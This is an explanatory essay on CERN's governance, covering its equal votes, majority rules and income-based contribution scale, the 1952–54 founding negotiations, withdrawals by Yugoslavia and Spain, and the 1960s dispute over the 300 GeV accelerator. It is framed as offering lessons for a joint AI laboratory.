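# CERN's equal votes and income-based contributions, and what a joint AI laboratory could take from them

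## CERN's Council, its voting rules and its budget scale

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory that straddles the Swiss-French border near Geneva. Its 25 member states are Israel and 24 European countries. The abbreviation comes from the Conseil européen pour la Recherche nucléaire, the body that drafted its founding treaty. CERN builds and runs accelerators, which drive particles to very high energies and make them collide so that physicists can study what the collisions produce. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 with the largest of these accelerators, the Large Hadron Collider.

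CERN was founded in the 1950s to restore Europe's standing in science after the Second World War and to have European states work together peacefully, according to *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Favre, 2017), a presentation from CERN's legal service. By 2017 CERN employed about 3,200 people. Some 13,000 more scientists, engineers and technicians came from other institutions to use its machines or help build them.

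People who want states to build advanced AI together often call for "a CERN for AI". Large accelerators, like the largest AI computing clusters, cost more than most countries would pay alone, and countries of very different sizes have shared CERN's costs for seven decades. Its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), bars the laboratory from work for military requirements and requires it to make its results generally available. The treaty also gives each member state one vote, regardless of how much it pays.

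Each member state has one vote, but states pay according to their national income, so Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia. Since 1991, the committee that advises CERN's governing Council on money has also counted votes by contribution for some decisions.

### The Council and the bodies around it

The Council is CERN's highest body. It sets scientific, technical and administrative policy, adopts the budget, appoints the head of the laboratory and approves programmes. At CERN, a programme is a defined activity, such as building and running one accelerator, and a state pays only for the programmes it takes part in. Every member state must take part in at least one of the programmes that make up CERN's core activity, the "basic programme".

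Each state may send up to two delegates, who share its vote. The Convention lets governments choose whom they like, but in practice, according to CERN's *Our Governance*, one delegate represents the government's administration and the other represents the country's scientific interests. This is probably because the Council's decisions require both. A new accelerator commits public money for a decade or more, which only a ministry can promise, but a ministry can hardly judge whether the machine is worth building without physicists. Sharing a vote also means that a country's officials and scientists must settle any disagreement before the vote. Scientific delegates can also lead the Council. Costas Fountas, a physicist whom Greece appointed as its scientific delegate in 2016, became a Vice-President of the Council in 2022 and was later elected President, according to AlphaGalileo's *Professor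 Costas Fountas elected as next President of the CERN Council*.

The President serves one-year terms, at most three in a row. While in office, the President is no longer a national delegate and must act impartially.

Two committees prepare the Council's decisions, and their membership follows opposite principles. The Finance Committee consists of representatives of all the member states, mostly officials from national administrations. It examines the budget, the accounts, the staff rules and the pension fund, and makes recommendations to the Council. It decides some matters itself, such as the award of contracts and the terms on which states pay their contributions. The committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022) list these duties and give each state one vote, as in the Council, but certain decisions also require a financial majority.

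The members of the Scientific Policy Committee are scientists and do not represent states. The committee elects them, and the Council then appoints them for their eminence, without regard to nationality. Some come from outside the member states. They assess the scientific merit of proposed work, such as a new machine, while a separate body considers who will pay for it. According to CERN's *Report by the Working Group on Organizational Issues* (2007), they also advise on priorities and on how CERN should divide its resources among its scientific activities.

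The Director-General runs the laboratory, usually for five years. Mark Thomson holds the post in 2026. The Director-General attends the Council without a vote but has a good deal of influence over what reaches it, through drawing up the budget estimates, submitting proposals in every field and serving as the Council's secretary. A member state that wants CERN to prepare a paper for the Council must ask the President and the Director-General in writing a month ahead. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government, and the Convention bars governments from trying to influence them.

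### The four majorities

CERN works by majority vote, and its Convention sets four different majorities. The table follows the list that CERN (2023) annexed to the Council's rules of procedure and shows how many votes each majority requires with 25 members.

| Majority | Votes needed | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of the states present and voting | More yes than no | Everything for which the Convention sets no other majority, such as the election of the President |
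| Two-thirds of the states present and voting | At least two yes for every no | The budget |
| Two-thirds of all member states | 17 | New programmes and changes to them; the scale of contributions and adjustments to it; appointment and dismissal of the Director-General; staff rules and financial rules; creation of committees; observer status; expulsion of a member that fails its obligations |
| Unanimity of all member states | 25 | Admission of new member states; amendments to the Convention |

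By number, most decisions fall in the top row. The ones that shape the organisation for years are nearly all in the third.

The effect of an abstention varies between rows of the table. In votes that count only the states present and voting, a state that abstains is not counted. Where the Convention requires two-thirds of all member states, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote. Nine states could therefore block a new accelerator by not attending. They could not block the yearly budget that way, because the other 16 would still be enough for a quorum, which is a majority of the states entitled to vote.

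If a decision needs two-thirds of all members and concerns a programme that only some of them have joined, two-thirds of the states in that programme must also be in favour. States outside a programme generally have no vote on its internal business.

The Convention also gives single states a few vetoes. When the Council launches a programme, it may set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit for that period. It may also cap the share of the programme's cost that any one state has to pay. It can later change any terms it has set only if no participating state votes against the change. The same rule applies if the Council wants to drop the original Geneva programme from the basic programme. An abstention does not block any of these changes.

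Delegates normally vote openly, and the minutes record how each state voted. They vote by secret ballot on elections, appointments and the admission of new members, and any two states can ask for a secret ballot on other matters. Delegates cannot vote by proxy.

### How a state loses its vote

Member states have equal votes regardless of how much they contribute, but a state can lose its vote by falling behind on payments. Under Article V of the Convention, a member state may not vote if its unpaid contributions exceed the amount due for the current and previous years combined. Greece's contribution for 2026 is CHF 12.4 million. If its 2025 contribution was about the same, it would keep its vote until its unpaid contributions passed roughly CHF 25 million. The same test applies to each programme separately, so a state can lose its vote on one programme and keep it on everything else.

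This threshold is lenient, and it treats large and small payers alike because each state's debt is measured against its own bill. But under the 2023 rules, a state that reaches the threshold loses its vote automatically, so the other members do not have to vote to punish it, which governments are often reluctant to do. The state also regains its vote automatically as soon as its debt falls below the threshold.

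The Council can also restore the vote earlier, by a two-thirds vote of all member states, if circumstances beyond the state's control prevented it from paying. The 2023 rules also require the state to explain its case and propose a plan for settling the debt. Under these rules, the Council considers the request at the start of the session, and the restored vote lasts only as long as the state keeps to the plan.

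### How CERN calculates each state's share

CERN's Convention bases members' contributions on net national income at factor cost. This is close to gross domestic product (GDP), the measure people often cite. GDP is the value of everything produced inside a country. To get from GDP to net national income at factor cost, statisticians add what residents earn abroad and subtract what foreigners earn in the country. They then subtract the wear of machines, buildings and other capital, which gives net national income at market prices. Finally, they subtract indirect taxes and add subsidies.

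For CERN's members this came to about 72% of GDP on average in 2013–2015. The ratio varies between countries, so the choice of measure affects their shares. A country where much of the output goes to foreign owners, or where a lot of capital wears out each year, pays less than it would on a GDP basis.

CERN's *Scale of Contributions 2018* (2017) shows the calculation at work. CERN took each state's net national income for 2013, 2014 and 2015 in the national currency, mostly from figures of the OECD, the club of richer economies that compiles such statistics. It converted each year's income into Swiss francs at that year's average exchange rate and took the plain average of the three results. A state's share is its average divided by the sum of all the members' averages:

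share of state *i* = average income of *i* in francs ÷ total average income of all member states in francs

Norway's income was about CHF 368 billion in 2013, 354 billion in 2014 and 288 billion in 2015, an average of 337 billion. The total for all members was 12,423 billion, so Norway's share for 2018 was 2.71%. Norway's income in kroner grew by more than 3% between 2013 and 2015. It fell in francs only because the krone lost value against the franc. A state whose currency weakens gets a smaller share of CERN's bill some years later, although each franc it owes costs more in its own currency.

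Not every member had published figures for net national income. For Bulgaria and Romania, CERN estimated it by multiplying GDP by the average ratio of net national income to GDP among the members that published both. CERN had already described this method for Bulgaria in 2009. The popular statement that contributions follow GDP is therefore correct for a few states.

The Council adopted the plain average in December 2009, to make shares steadier from year to year and to allow approval in June instead of December. CERN still used the older method for the 2011 scale, which appears in its *2011 Budget* (2010). That method gave the years 2007, 2008 and 2009 weights of −7/6, 2/6 and 11/6. These weights come from fitting a straight line to the three years' incomes and extending it to the budget year, 2011. The idea was presumably to charge states according to their present rather than past income.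 But extending a trend exaggerates any sudden change. Finland's income was about €131 billion in 2007, €135 billion in 2008 and, in the financial crisis, €121 billion in 2009. The old formula turned this into €115 billion, less than in any of the three years, while a plain average gives €129 billion.

The Council can adjust the formula's result in two ways, each requiring the votes of two-thirds of all member states. It may set the cap on any one state's share of a programme, and it may change a state's contribution to take account of special circumstances, in particular a national income per head below an amount that the Council has chosen. Neither adjustment affected the 2018 scale, in which all 22 states that were then members owed exactly the share that the formula produced.

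Under the Convention, the Council decides on a scale every three years, but it now approves a new one each year. In June 2026 it approved the 2027 scale on the Finance Committee's recommendation, "thereby confirming the correctness of the calculation" (CERN, *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council*, 2026). This wording suggests there is little to negotiate. A state that wants to pay less has to ask openly for an exception or get the formula changed, and either way it needs 16 other states to agree.

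### The 2026 figures

The scale fixes how the members divide the bill. The size of the bill depends on the budget, which the Council adjusts for changes in costs: for 2026, as CERN reported from the Council's session of December 2025, this meant an increase in contributions of 0.39%. CERN puts the members' contributions for 2026 at CHF 1,232 million in all. (Its page with these figures mentions "revised arrangements" of December 2025 for calculating the scale. The document it cites for them is the yearly paper on cost indexation, so this is no evidence of a new formula.)

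The table starts with the smallest payer. The last column adds up the shares from the top.

| Member state | Share (%) | CHF million | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 0.17 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Slovenia | 0.27 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Serbia | 0.32 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Bulgaria | 0.42 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Slovakia | 0.53 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Hungary | 0.76 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Greece | 1.01 | 12.4 | 3.5 |
| Portugal | 1.10 | 13.6 | 4.6 |
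| Finland | 1.24 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Czech Republic | 1.31 | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Romania | 1.43 | 17.6 | 8.6 |
| Denmark | 1.87 | 23.1 | 10.4 |
| Austria | 2.12 | 26.1 | 12.5 |
| Israel | 2.33 | 28.8 | 14.9 |
| Norway | 2.51 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Sweden | 2.52 | 31.1 | 19.9 |
| Belgium | 2.82 | 34.7 | 22.7 |
| Poland | 3.31 | 40.8 | 26.0 |
| Switzerland | 3.77 | 46.5 | 29.8 |
| Netherlands | 5.06 | 62.3 | 34.9 |
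| Spain | 7.01 | 86.4 | 41.9 |
| Italy | 9.64 | 118.8 | 51.5 |
| France | 12.96 | 159.7 | 64.5 |
| United Kingdom | 15.07 | 185.7 | 79.6 |
| Germany | 20.44 | 251.9 | 100.0 |

Germany, the United Kingdom and France pay almost half of the budget and have three of the 25 votes. If all 25 states vote, a simple majority is 13, and the 13 smallest payers contribute about 12.5% of the money, or CHF 155 million. A new programme needs 17 votes, and the 17 smallest payers contribute about 22.7%. The other eight states, from Poland to Germany, pay 77.3%, or CHF 952 million, but could not block a new programme even if they all voted against it. Blocking one takes nine states, so the nine smallest payers could do it while contributing 5.8% between them.

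These are extreme cases rather than forecasts, since states have no particular reason to divide by size over a question of physics. In principle, the outvoted states could also avoid paying, because they fund only the programmes they join. But CERN could hardly build a large accelerator on the remaining 22.7% of its income. A majority of states can therefore approve a machine while contributing far too little to build it, which largely explains why the Council tries so hard to avoid deciding by a count of votes.

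### Consensus

CERN says it aims for "a consensus as close as possible to unanimity", even where a simple majority would be enough. Under the 2023 rules, a proposal has consensus when it has the general support of the member states, the Council holds no vote, and no member state has voiced an objection.

Unanimity of all member states requires 25 votes in favour, while consensus requires only that no government objects. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent, without voting for it. A government willing to object openly has a veto under either rule. Older CERN papers do not always use "consensus" in this sense. In 2006 the Council's President proposed making a decision about European strategy by consensus, and explained this as approval by all the member states represented and voting, which is a vote with no one against.

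Only a few decisions require consensus. The Council may require it for matters of major importance, to secure strong political support, and the 2023 rules include three examples. All concern states seeking closer ties with CERN: the Council's first expression of interest after a state asks to be considered for membership, the admission of a state as an associate on the way to membership, and the admission of other associates. None of these requirements is in the Convention. The Council adopts its own rules of procedure, and the Convention sets no special majority for this, so a simple majority could presumably change them.

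Everywhere else, delegates try for consensus, but the ordinary majorities apply if they fail. The Finance Committee "strives for" consensus, and in the election of a President it is "desirable". An objecting state can hold out for changes, but its bargaining position is weaker than it would be with a veto because the others can eventually vote. It is hard to tell from outside how often they do. The public summary of the June 2026 session consists largely of approvals "on the recommendation of the Finance Committee" and contains no vote counts. This is consistent with a body that rarely divides, but such a summary might also leave out a divided vote.

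Member states reach much of their agreement before the Council meets. Papers normally go out two weeks ahead. The Finance Committee, where every member state has a seat, meets before every ordinary session. Governments have therefore usually had a chance to object to the cost, and management to answer, before the Council takes up a matter.

Delegates also use straw votes, which are informal, non-binding polls of where the states stand. CERN's *Report of the Working Group on the Procedure for Future Elections* (2009) describes how a straw vote can be used in choosing a chair for the Scientific Policy Committee. The committee recommends a candidate, whom the Council can interview in September. If a straw vote then shows that the candidate would not get the necessary majority in December, the Council asks for another name, so the first candidate doesn't have to lose a formal vote.

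The same report sets out a more elaborate procedure for choosing the President of the Council. In September the delegates hold secret ballots, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each round until one has a majority. The formal election follows in December, with only that candidate standing. Because the contest takes place three months before the recorded decision, the losing side can support the winner by then. The working group also asked the Council to balance larger and smaller states, as far as possible, when it fills the leading chairs, so a state's size matters there even though it doesn't affect the weight of its vote. A similar process seems to precede the appointment of Director-General. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twentieth Session of the Council* (2024) reports that "convergence" had been reached on Mark Thomson.

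When a proposal runs into trouble, the Council usually sends it back. Any member state can move to refer a matter back to its author or to postpone it, but the motion needs a second state's support and then a simple majority. Staff pay and conditions also have a conciliation procedure. If the Council rejects an amended proposal for a second time, a group of nine looks for a solution, with three members each from the governments, the management and the staff association.

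The strictest referral rule applies to proposals that need a positive recommendation from the Finance Committee. If a proposal arrives without one, the Council discusses it and returns it to the management for changes or to the committee for reconsideration. If the committee withholds its recommendation a second time, the Council may then vote on the proposal, with one vote for each state. The Finance Committee, where voting takes account of contributions as well as the number of states, can therefore delay a proposal but cannot formally defeat it.

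## The founding agreement, 1949–1954

European governments first adopted CERN's equal vote in February 1952, for a provisional body that planned the laboratory on a small budget. They kept it in the Convention of July 1953, when they expected the laboratory to cost about 130 million Swiss francs over seven years.

### A subject close to atomic energy

In December 1949 the European Movement, which campaigned for European unity, held a cultural conference in Lausanne. The French physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message proposing an international laboratory with more money than any national laboratory could have. He argued that states would find it easier to cooperate in science than in other fields because fewer material and national interests were at stake. Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy commission, read the message out and gave an accompanying speech in which he raised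 nuclear physics, which de Broglie had not mentioned.

Kowarski, who had first-hand experience of the planning, explained in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that governments were willing to fund atomic energy but wanted to keep it secret and national. The physicists therefore chose high-energy physics, which studies particles with accelerators. It was close enough to uranium fission for success to help national programmes, but it avoided the work that governments guarded.

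In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate in the American delegation to UNESCO's General Conference, won a resolution authorising UNESCO to help set up regional research laboratories. The resolution names no field, but according to a press report from Florence, *Prof. Rabi of U. S. at Unesco Parley Asks Setting Up*, Rabi suggested starting with nuclear physics in Western Europe. UNESCO would only help start the laboratory, and the participating states would pay for it and run it.

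Krige (2004) argues in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that the United States, which did not intend to join the laboratory, wanted it mainly because of West Germany. Washington wanted the country to recover as a barrier to communism, but within European institutions that would limit its independence. A shared laboratory that did no military work would revive German physics while containing it. American science also drew on European basic research, especially as American physicists returned to weapons work on the hydrogen bomb. Krige adds that an open laboratory gave American scientists a discreet way to learn what their foreign colleagues, including Soviet ones, could do.

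These aims also ruled out a nuclear reactor. Rabi thought a reactor would pull governments back towards their national interests and their separate dealings with Washington. The French were promoting one anyway, and it would necessarily have excluded Germany, as Krige (2005) points out in *CERN's Early History Revisited*.

In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), Schopper, a former Director-General of CERN, objected that Rabi had largely summed up what European physicists and campaigners had already proposed, and had then left the matter to Europeans. Schopper also recalled that Rabi saw CERN as a peaceful compensation for the atomic bomb. His account is compatible with Krige's, which explains American policy and does not assign credit for the idea. Neither account links the United States to the voting rules, which the Europeans wrote later.

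### The provisional agreement of 1952

Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, turned the resolution into a plan. He chose physicists as consultants himself instead of asking governments for official experts, which was the usual course. Governments met only after the consultants had worked out what to build. The consultants proposed two accelerators, a very large one and a smaller one that CERN could finish sooner. They also advised starting with a provisional organisation, funded with $200,000 to $250,000 for 12 to 18 months, so that governments could get used to working together before they committed larger sums.

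Eleven governments signed the resulting agreement. Nine signed in Geneva on 15 February 1952, and Belgium and Norway had followed by early May. Each could send two representatives to the provisional Council but had only one vote. They promised very different amounts. West Germany offered $35,000, Italy $25,000 and Norway no more than $5,000, while Denmark contributed in kind by opening Niels Bohr's Institute for Theoretical Physics in Copenhagen to the project. Weighting votes by payment would have meant putting a monetary value on Denmark's contribution, for a body that could do little except plan.

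The agreement took effect only when five states had joined and their promised contributions had reached $100,000. This took less than three months, and Kowarski attributes the speed to how little the governments had to pay.

### From the provisional agreement to the Convention

Britain was an observer in the provisional organisation, not a member, though it gave money. According to Kowarski, the difference was never very noticeable. In January 1953 Ben Lockspeiser, the head of Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, took a leading part in the provisional Council's discussion of the draft Convention and the division of costs. In February the government told Parliament that it was ready in principle to join if the Convention's terms were acceptable (Hansard, 1953). Lockspeiser then chaired the working group on administrative and financial questions. Britain, which was to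 be one of the two largest contributors, therefore helped to write the financial terms before it had a vote.

It is not clear who proposed equal votes, or whether anyone argued for weighted ones. Kowarski does not discuss the question, and the treaties contain only the result. The answer may be in the amendments Britain submitted in 1953 to the European Council for Nuclear Research's *Draft Convention Establishing a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), or in Krige's *From the provisional organization to the permanent CERN, May 1952-September 1954* (1985), a set of case studies of the main decisions. The simplest explanation is that the drafters kept the rule from the 1952 agreement. The eleven states and Britain approved the finished draft unanimously, according to CERN's *The convention is complete*.

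Nine states signed on 1 July 1953 and the other three by the end of the year. The treaty fixed each state's share of the cost until the end of 1956, after which the income formula would apply. The shares below come from the original text, which the Dutch government printed in its Tractatenblad as *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953). The states are listed in the order they ratified, and the last column gives a running total of their shares.

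| Founding member | Share (%) | Ratified | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23.84 | 30 December 1953 | 23.84 |
| Switzerland | 3.71 | 12 February 1954 | 27.55 |
| Denmark | 2.48 | 5 April 1954 | 30.03 |
| Netherlands | 3.68 | 15 June 1954 | 33.71 |
| Greece | 0.97 | 7 July 1954 | 34.68 |
| Sweden | 4.98 | 15 July 1954 | 39.66 |
| Belgium | 4.88 | 19 July 1954 | 44.54 |
| France | 23.84 | 29 September 1954 | 68.38 |
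| West Germany | 17.70 | 29 September 1954 | 86.08 |
| Norway | 1.79 | 4 October 1954 | 87.87 |
| Yugoslavia | 1.93 | 9 February 1955 | 89.80 |
| Italy | 10.20 | 24 February 1955 | 100.00 |

Britain and France have the same share to two decimal places. National incomes rarely match so closely, so the figure was probably set partly by negotiation.

Greece and Yugoslavia paid even less than the table shows. Eight of the other states offered to cover part of the two countries' contributions until the end of 1956, though Norway's offer was subject to confirmation. This reduced Greece's share to 0.35% and Yugoslavia's to 0.65%. The stated purpose was to let both take part as full members, so each kept a full vote while paying about a third of its assessed share.

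The three largest contributors had a quarter of the votes and owed 65% of the money. Their votes also protected them less than they would today, because the original text required only a simple majority of the states voting to pass the budget. The seven smallest contributors, who together paid 19.4%, could have passed it against the other five. The present two-thirds requirement dates from the 1971 amendments.

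Other terms limited what a majority could impose on the large contributors. No state had to pay more than 25% of the basic programme, a ceiling just above the British and French shares. The treaty listed the two accelerators in that programme, and a state could decline to pay for anything further and could leave after seven years. The states had unanimously agreed on the most expensive question, which machines to build, before the Council first voted. This agreement probably did more than any voting rule to make equal votes acceptable to the large contributors.

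Kowarski and Krige show what each large state had to gain, though neither describes a bargain in which one accepted a single vote in return for something else. For West Germany, full membership was a large gain. In 1950 it had only limited sovereignty and did not yet belong to UNESCO, and an Allied law of 1946 prohibited applied nuclear physics and reactor construction there. In 1953 Werner Heisenberg signed the agreement for West Germany on the same terms as the other states.

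In Krige's account, French support fitted the Schuman Plan of May 1950, under which France accepted German recovery on condition that coal and steel production came under supranational control. A common laboratory applied a similar idea to physics. France got neither the reactor nor the site, which the provisional Council awarded to Geneva over Longjumeau, near Paris. Britain seems, from its conduct, to have had less interest in European integration for its own sake. It got a laboratory with a capped bill and a limited programme, although it is uncertain which of these terms it had asked for.

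### Seven states and three-quarters of the money

The Convention could enter into force only when seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland, because the laboratory would be on Swiss territory. Together, these states had to account for at least 75% of the contributions in the first scale. Founding CERN therefore depended partly on how much the states contributed, although decisions about running it could be made by counting states alone.

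The contribution requirement delayed CERN's Convention. Belgium became the seventh state to ratify on 19 July 1954, and Switzerland had ratified in February, but the seven owed only 44.54% of the contributions, too little for the treaty to take effect. France and West Germany both ratified on 29 September, bringing the total to 86.08%. Adding only one of their shares would have left the total too low.

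The thresholds also kept the large states from deciding alone. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy together owed 75.58% of contributions, which met the financial condition, but they still needed three more states, including Switzerland. Neither Britain nor France could block the treaty alone, because the other eleven states owed 76.16%. Either could have blocked it together with any other state except Greece. Switzerland, which owed 3.71%, was the only state with a veto, and it had one because of its location.

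The financial condition protected the states that ratified early. Without it, if only small payers had joined, they would have had to build two accelerators among themselves. When the new Council first met, on 7 October 1954, ten states had joined. Their shares still fell short of the whole cost, and dividing it among them raised the British and French shares to about 27.1% each. The drafters had foreseen this and set the ceiling on a state's share at 30% for 1954 instead of 25%.

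Until the end of 1954, founding states that had signed the agreement without yet ratifying it could attend the Council, but they could vote only if they had paid their contribution.

The organisers began excavating the site at Meyrin, outside Geneva, on 17 May 1954, before the treaty took effect, when only Britain, Switzerland and Denmark had ratified it. By late September the project employed 120 people, and the governments had spent about 3.7 million francs since 1952. Much of this would have been wasted if France or Germany had refused to ratify, though Kowarski writes that those in charge would hardly have called it a gamble.

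### Military work, publication and secrecy

Article II of the Convention bans CERN from military work and requires it to make its results available, but these rules do not apply to its members. A member government may run a weapons programme at home, and the Convention does not stop it from using CERN's published results.

Article III requires member states to make it easier to exchange people and relevant scientific and technical information. But no state has to communicate information, or allow others to communicate it, if "it considers" that this would harm its security, and the article gives the Council no power to review that judgement. A member may therefore withhold information it already has, although the knowledge that CERN produces is open. CERN's present Convention keeps all three provisions.

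The conference that adopted the Convention also recommended that CERN's agreement with Switzerland let the Swiss take all appropriate measures for their own security in an international emergency in Europe. The Swiss would then have to approach CERN as soon as possible to agree on how to protect its interests.

These clauses originated in the dilemma of 1949. The Lausanne conference had already stressed the peaceful side of nuclear science. American officials also feared leaks to the Soviet Union, because France's atomic energy commission employed prominent communist scientists. Krige argues that limiting the laboratory to unclassified work helped with this problem. The clauses were also useful at home. In July 1953, the British government reported the signing to Parliament in a short statement, recorded in Hansard, that described the research as fundamental and promised that the results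 would be public. In Geneva, the authorities campaigned for the laboratory against local opposition and won a referendum with over 70% of the vote.

They also made equal votes less risky. A state that lost a vote might have to pay for physics it did not want, but the majority could not turn the laboratory to military use, keep the results for itself or make the losing state reveal a secret. Britain could therefore accept that communist Yugoslavia had the same vote, which is hard to imagine in an organisation that did weapons research.

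The order of events suggests, however, that the ban on military work and the duty to publish were not conditions for equal votes. The provisional agreement of 1952 had equal votes but neither clause. It limited the provisional body to planning and to fundamental research on high-energy particles. This choice of subject had probably already removed most of the danger, and the Convention then made it binding. To protect itself from an expensive budget, a large contributor had to rely instead on the spending ceiling, its right to stay out of new programmes and, after seven years, its right to leave.

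## Withdrawals and threats to withdraw, 1961–2009

Member states could first use the Convention's right to withdraw on 29 September 1961, seven years after the treaty took effect, and Yugoslavia gave notice that day. Spain is the only other member to have left, and it later rejoined. Larger states have used the possibility of leaving, or of staying out of a new accelerator, to bargain over money.

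### The exit rule

A state withdraws by writing to the President of the Council. It remains a member until the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, and CERN's financial year is the calendar year. A state that gives notice in 2027 therefore pays until the end of 2028, which is almost two years if it writes in January and little more than one if it writes in December. The Council does not vote on a withdrawal, but the state must first complete any minimum period the Council has set for a programme the state has joined.

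Other articles of the Convention, in the text CERN publishes, make leaving expensive in the long run. If CERN closes, only the remaining members share what is left, so a state that has left gets nothing back for what it helped build, though it also escapes any deficit. A state that joins later or returns must make a special contribution towards the machines the others have already paid for, which reduces what the other members owe.

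### Yugoslavia and Spain

Yugoslavia had trouble paying almost from the start. Other states covered about two-thirds of its assessed share until the end of 1956, and in 1958 the Finance Committee was considering CERN's *Measures Arising from the Partial Failure of Greece and Yugoslavia to Pay*. In May 1961 the Yugoslav government warned the Council informally that it would leave. According to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*, the government gave formal notice in September that it would leave at the end of that year. Under the exit rule as it now stands, Yugoslavia would have had to stay until the end of 1962. The other members evidently let it go a year early, presumably because they did not expect it to pay.

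The departure cost them little. Yugoslavia's founding share was 1.93%, and spreading that over the remaining states adds about 2% to each bill.

Greece had the same difficulty but stayed. CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA* includes a December 1961 resolution on Greece's contribution, from the session at which the Council also dealt with Yugoslavia's position. It lists others from 1994, 1999 and 2016, the last to settle Greece's arrears. A poor member could therefore get the Council to consider its case without threatening to withdraw.

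Spain, which joined in 1961, also began by asking for relief. CERN's *Spain quits* records that the other members reduced its contribution by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966. The shrinking discounts suggest that the members planned for Spain to pay its full share by 1967. But in September 1966 the Spanish government asked for a further 35% reduction "from 1967 onwards", and the Finance Committee refused. A discount with no end date would have been a standing exception to the income formula, and other members could then have asked for one too.

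Spain gave notice of withdrawal, then asked the Council in 1968 to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay. The threat gained Spain more time but no more money, and in June 1969 Spain reported that it had found no way to stay. Its withdrawal took effect retroactively from 31 December 1968, though CERN's list of members gives the year as 1969.

Spain applied to return in 1982. It had left because it could not afford its share of a growing budget, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982). CERN now expected its budget to stay flat, after inflation, for the next four years. Because Spain was not a founding member, its readmission needed the votes of all the member states. The Council approved it in June 1982 and passed a resolution on Spain's special contribution the same day. Spain became a member again in 1983, 14 years after leaving, on the ordinary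 terms for a newcomer. That year it also set up a national programme for particle physics, and CERN's *Spain rejoins* dates the revival of the field in Spain from then.

### The 300 GeV accelerator, 1964–1971

The most serious conflict of CERN's first decades was over the successor to its main accelerator, which brought protons to 28 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The conflict involved no withdrawal from the organisation. In 1964 CERN's engineers published a design for a 300 GeV machine that would take eight years to build and cost nearly CHF 1.8 billion. Almost everyone assumed that it would not fit at Geneva and that another region should benefit from it. The plan therefore required a second laboratory and changes to CERN's Convention, which provided for only one.

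Pestre (1992) uses the Council's papers to trace the dispute over the laboratory's site in *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s*, a preliminary study for the history of CERN. Nine states offered 22 sites. CERN's leaders wanted to choose as late as possible because they feared that a government would refuse to pay for a laboratory built in another country.

They also tried to make the choice on technical grounds. A panel of three senior Council figures from the Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland, which had offered no sites, graded each site on its ground, services and how willing people would be to live there. The French and Italian sites came first in two of the three categories, and the Greek site came last in all three. The Council took note of the panel's report in December 1967 without discussing it. Every government except the French then sent criticisms. Belgium said that adding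 up scores for rock hardness, climate and housing was bound to be subjective.

By then Germany had stopped the project for another reason. Robert Wilson, the head of the new American laboratory near Chicago, had replaced the design he inherited with one that was expected to deliver more energy for less money. In November 1967 a German government advisory committee of scientists, industrialists and officials asked why CERN was not doing the same. Governments had objected to the cost of CERN's projects before, but none had publicly challenged its engineering. CERN's physicists spent the winter answering the committee's questions, and in the spring the German delegation said it was satisfied.

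In June 1968 Britain refused to take part in CERN's planned second laboratory. Four months earlier its government had been promoting a British site, at Mundford, "in the best possible light" (Hansard (1968)). Pestre attributes the refusal to Britain's financial difficulties and to politics, since de Gaulle had recently vetoed British entry to the European Common Market. Brian Flowers, the British delegate who announced the decision, told the Council that he personally regretted it. Britain stayed in CERN and went on paying for the existing laboratory.

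Britain contributed about a quarter of CERN's budget. According to Europhysics News (1970), six states (Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland) were willing to go ahead without it, but only if they paid no more than they had originally expected. CERN therefore cut the planned cost by 25%, from CHF 1,776 million to CHF 1,335 million, which was about the amount Britain would have paid. The six would get a machine that started at 200 GeV, with one experimental area.

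Five of the six states wanted the laboratory on their own territory. John Adams, the British engineer whom the Council had chosen to lead the project, concluded that the Council could not settle this by its usual methods and left it to the governments. Pestre repeats an account by Goldsmith and Shaw in which France agreed to support the Belgian site if Belgium bought French Mirage fighters. In December 1969 Germany confirmed that it would take part, but added that its cabinet would "consider this matter again" if Drensteinfurt, the German site, was not chosen. Ministers of the six states were to meet in late January 1970, but Germany's foreign minister asked for a postponement shortly beforehand, and the meeting never took place. Pestre thinks the German government had realised that the others would not support Drensteinfurt.

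In a handwritten note four weeks later, Adams first proposed building the machine next to the current laboratory after all. CERN could then use its 28 GeV accelerator to feed protons into the new one, and could also use its existing workshops, staff and an experimental hall. The next table compares the successive plans.

| Plan | Site | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before Britain's refusal | New laboratory | 300 GeV | CHF 1,776 million (1967 prices) |
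| June 1969, without Britain | New laboratory | 200 GeV, later 300 | CHF 1,335 million (1967 prices), or 1,431 million (1969 prices) |
| Adams's proposal, March 1970 | Next to CERN | 150 GeV, later 300 | About CHF 750 million (1969 prices) |
| Approved in February 1971 | Next to CERN | 200 GeV, then 300, with room for 400 | About half the original cost, by Adams's account |

Two technical changes made it easier to win support for the project. One was to bend and focus the beam with separate magnets, as Robert Wilson's laboratory did. In CERN's earlier accelerators, each magnet did both jobs, which required a tapered gap between its poles and limited the field at the centre to about 1.3 tesla. Separate bending magnets could reach about 1.8 tesla, so a ring of a given size could hold faster protons. The younger engineer who drew up CERN's version, also named Wilson but unrelated to Robert,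 recalls in his memoir *Sir John Adams* (Wilson, 2011) that his seniors had earlier told him not to rock the boat with it.

The other change was to leave gaps in the ring so that CERN could install half of the bending magnets at first and add the rest when it had the money. Wilson remembers this as very useful when member states complained of financial trouble. Adams also chose some members of the redesign committee to reassure sceptics in Germany and Britain that the committee was estimating costs and staff numbers the way they wanted.

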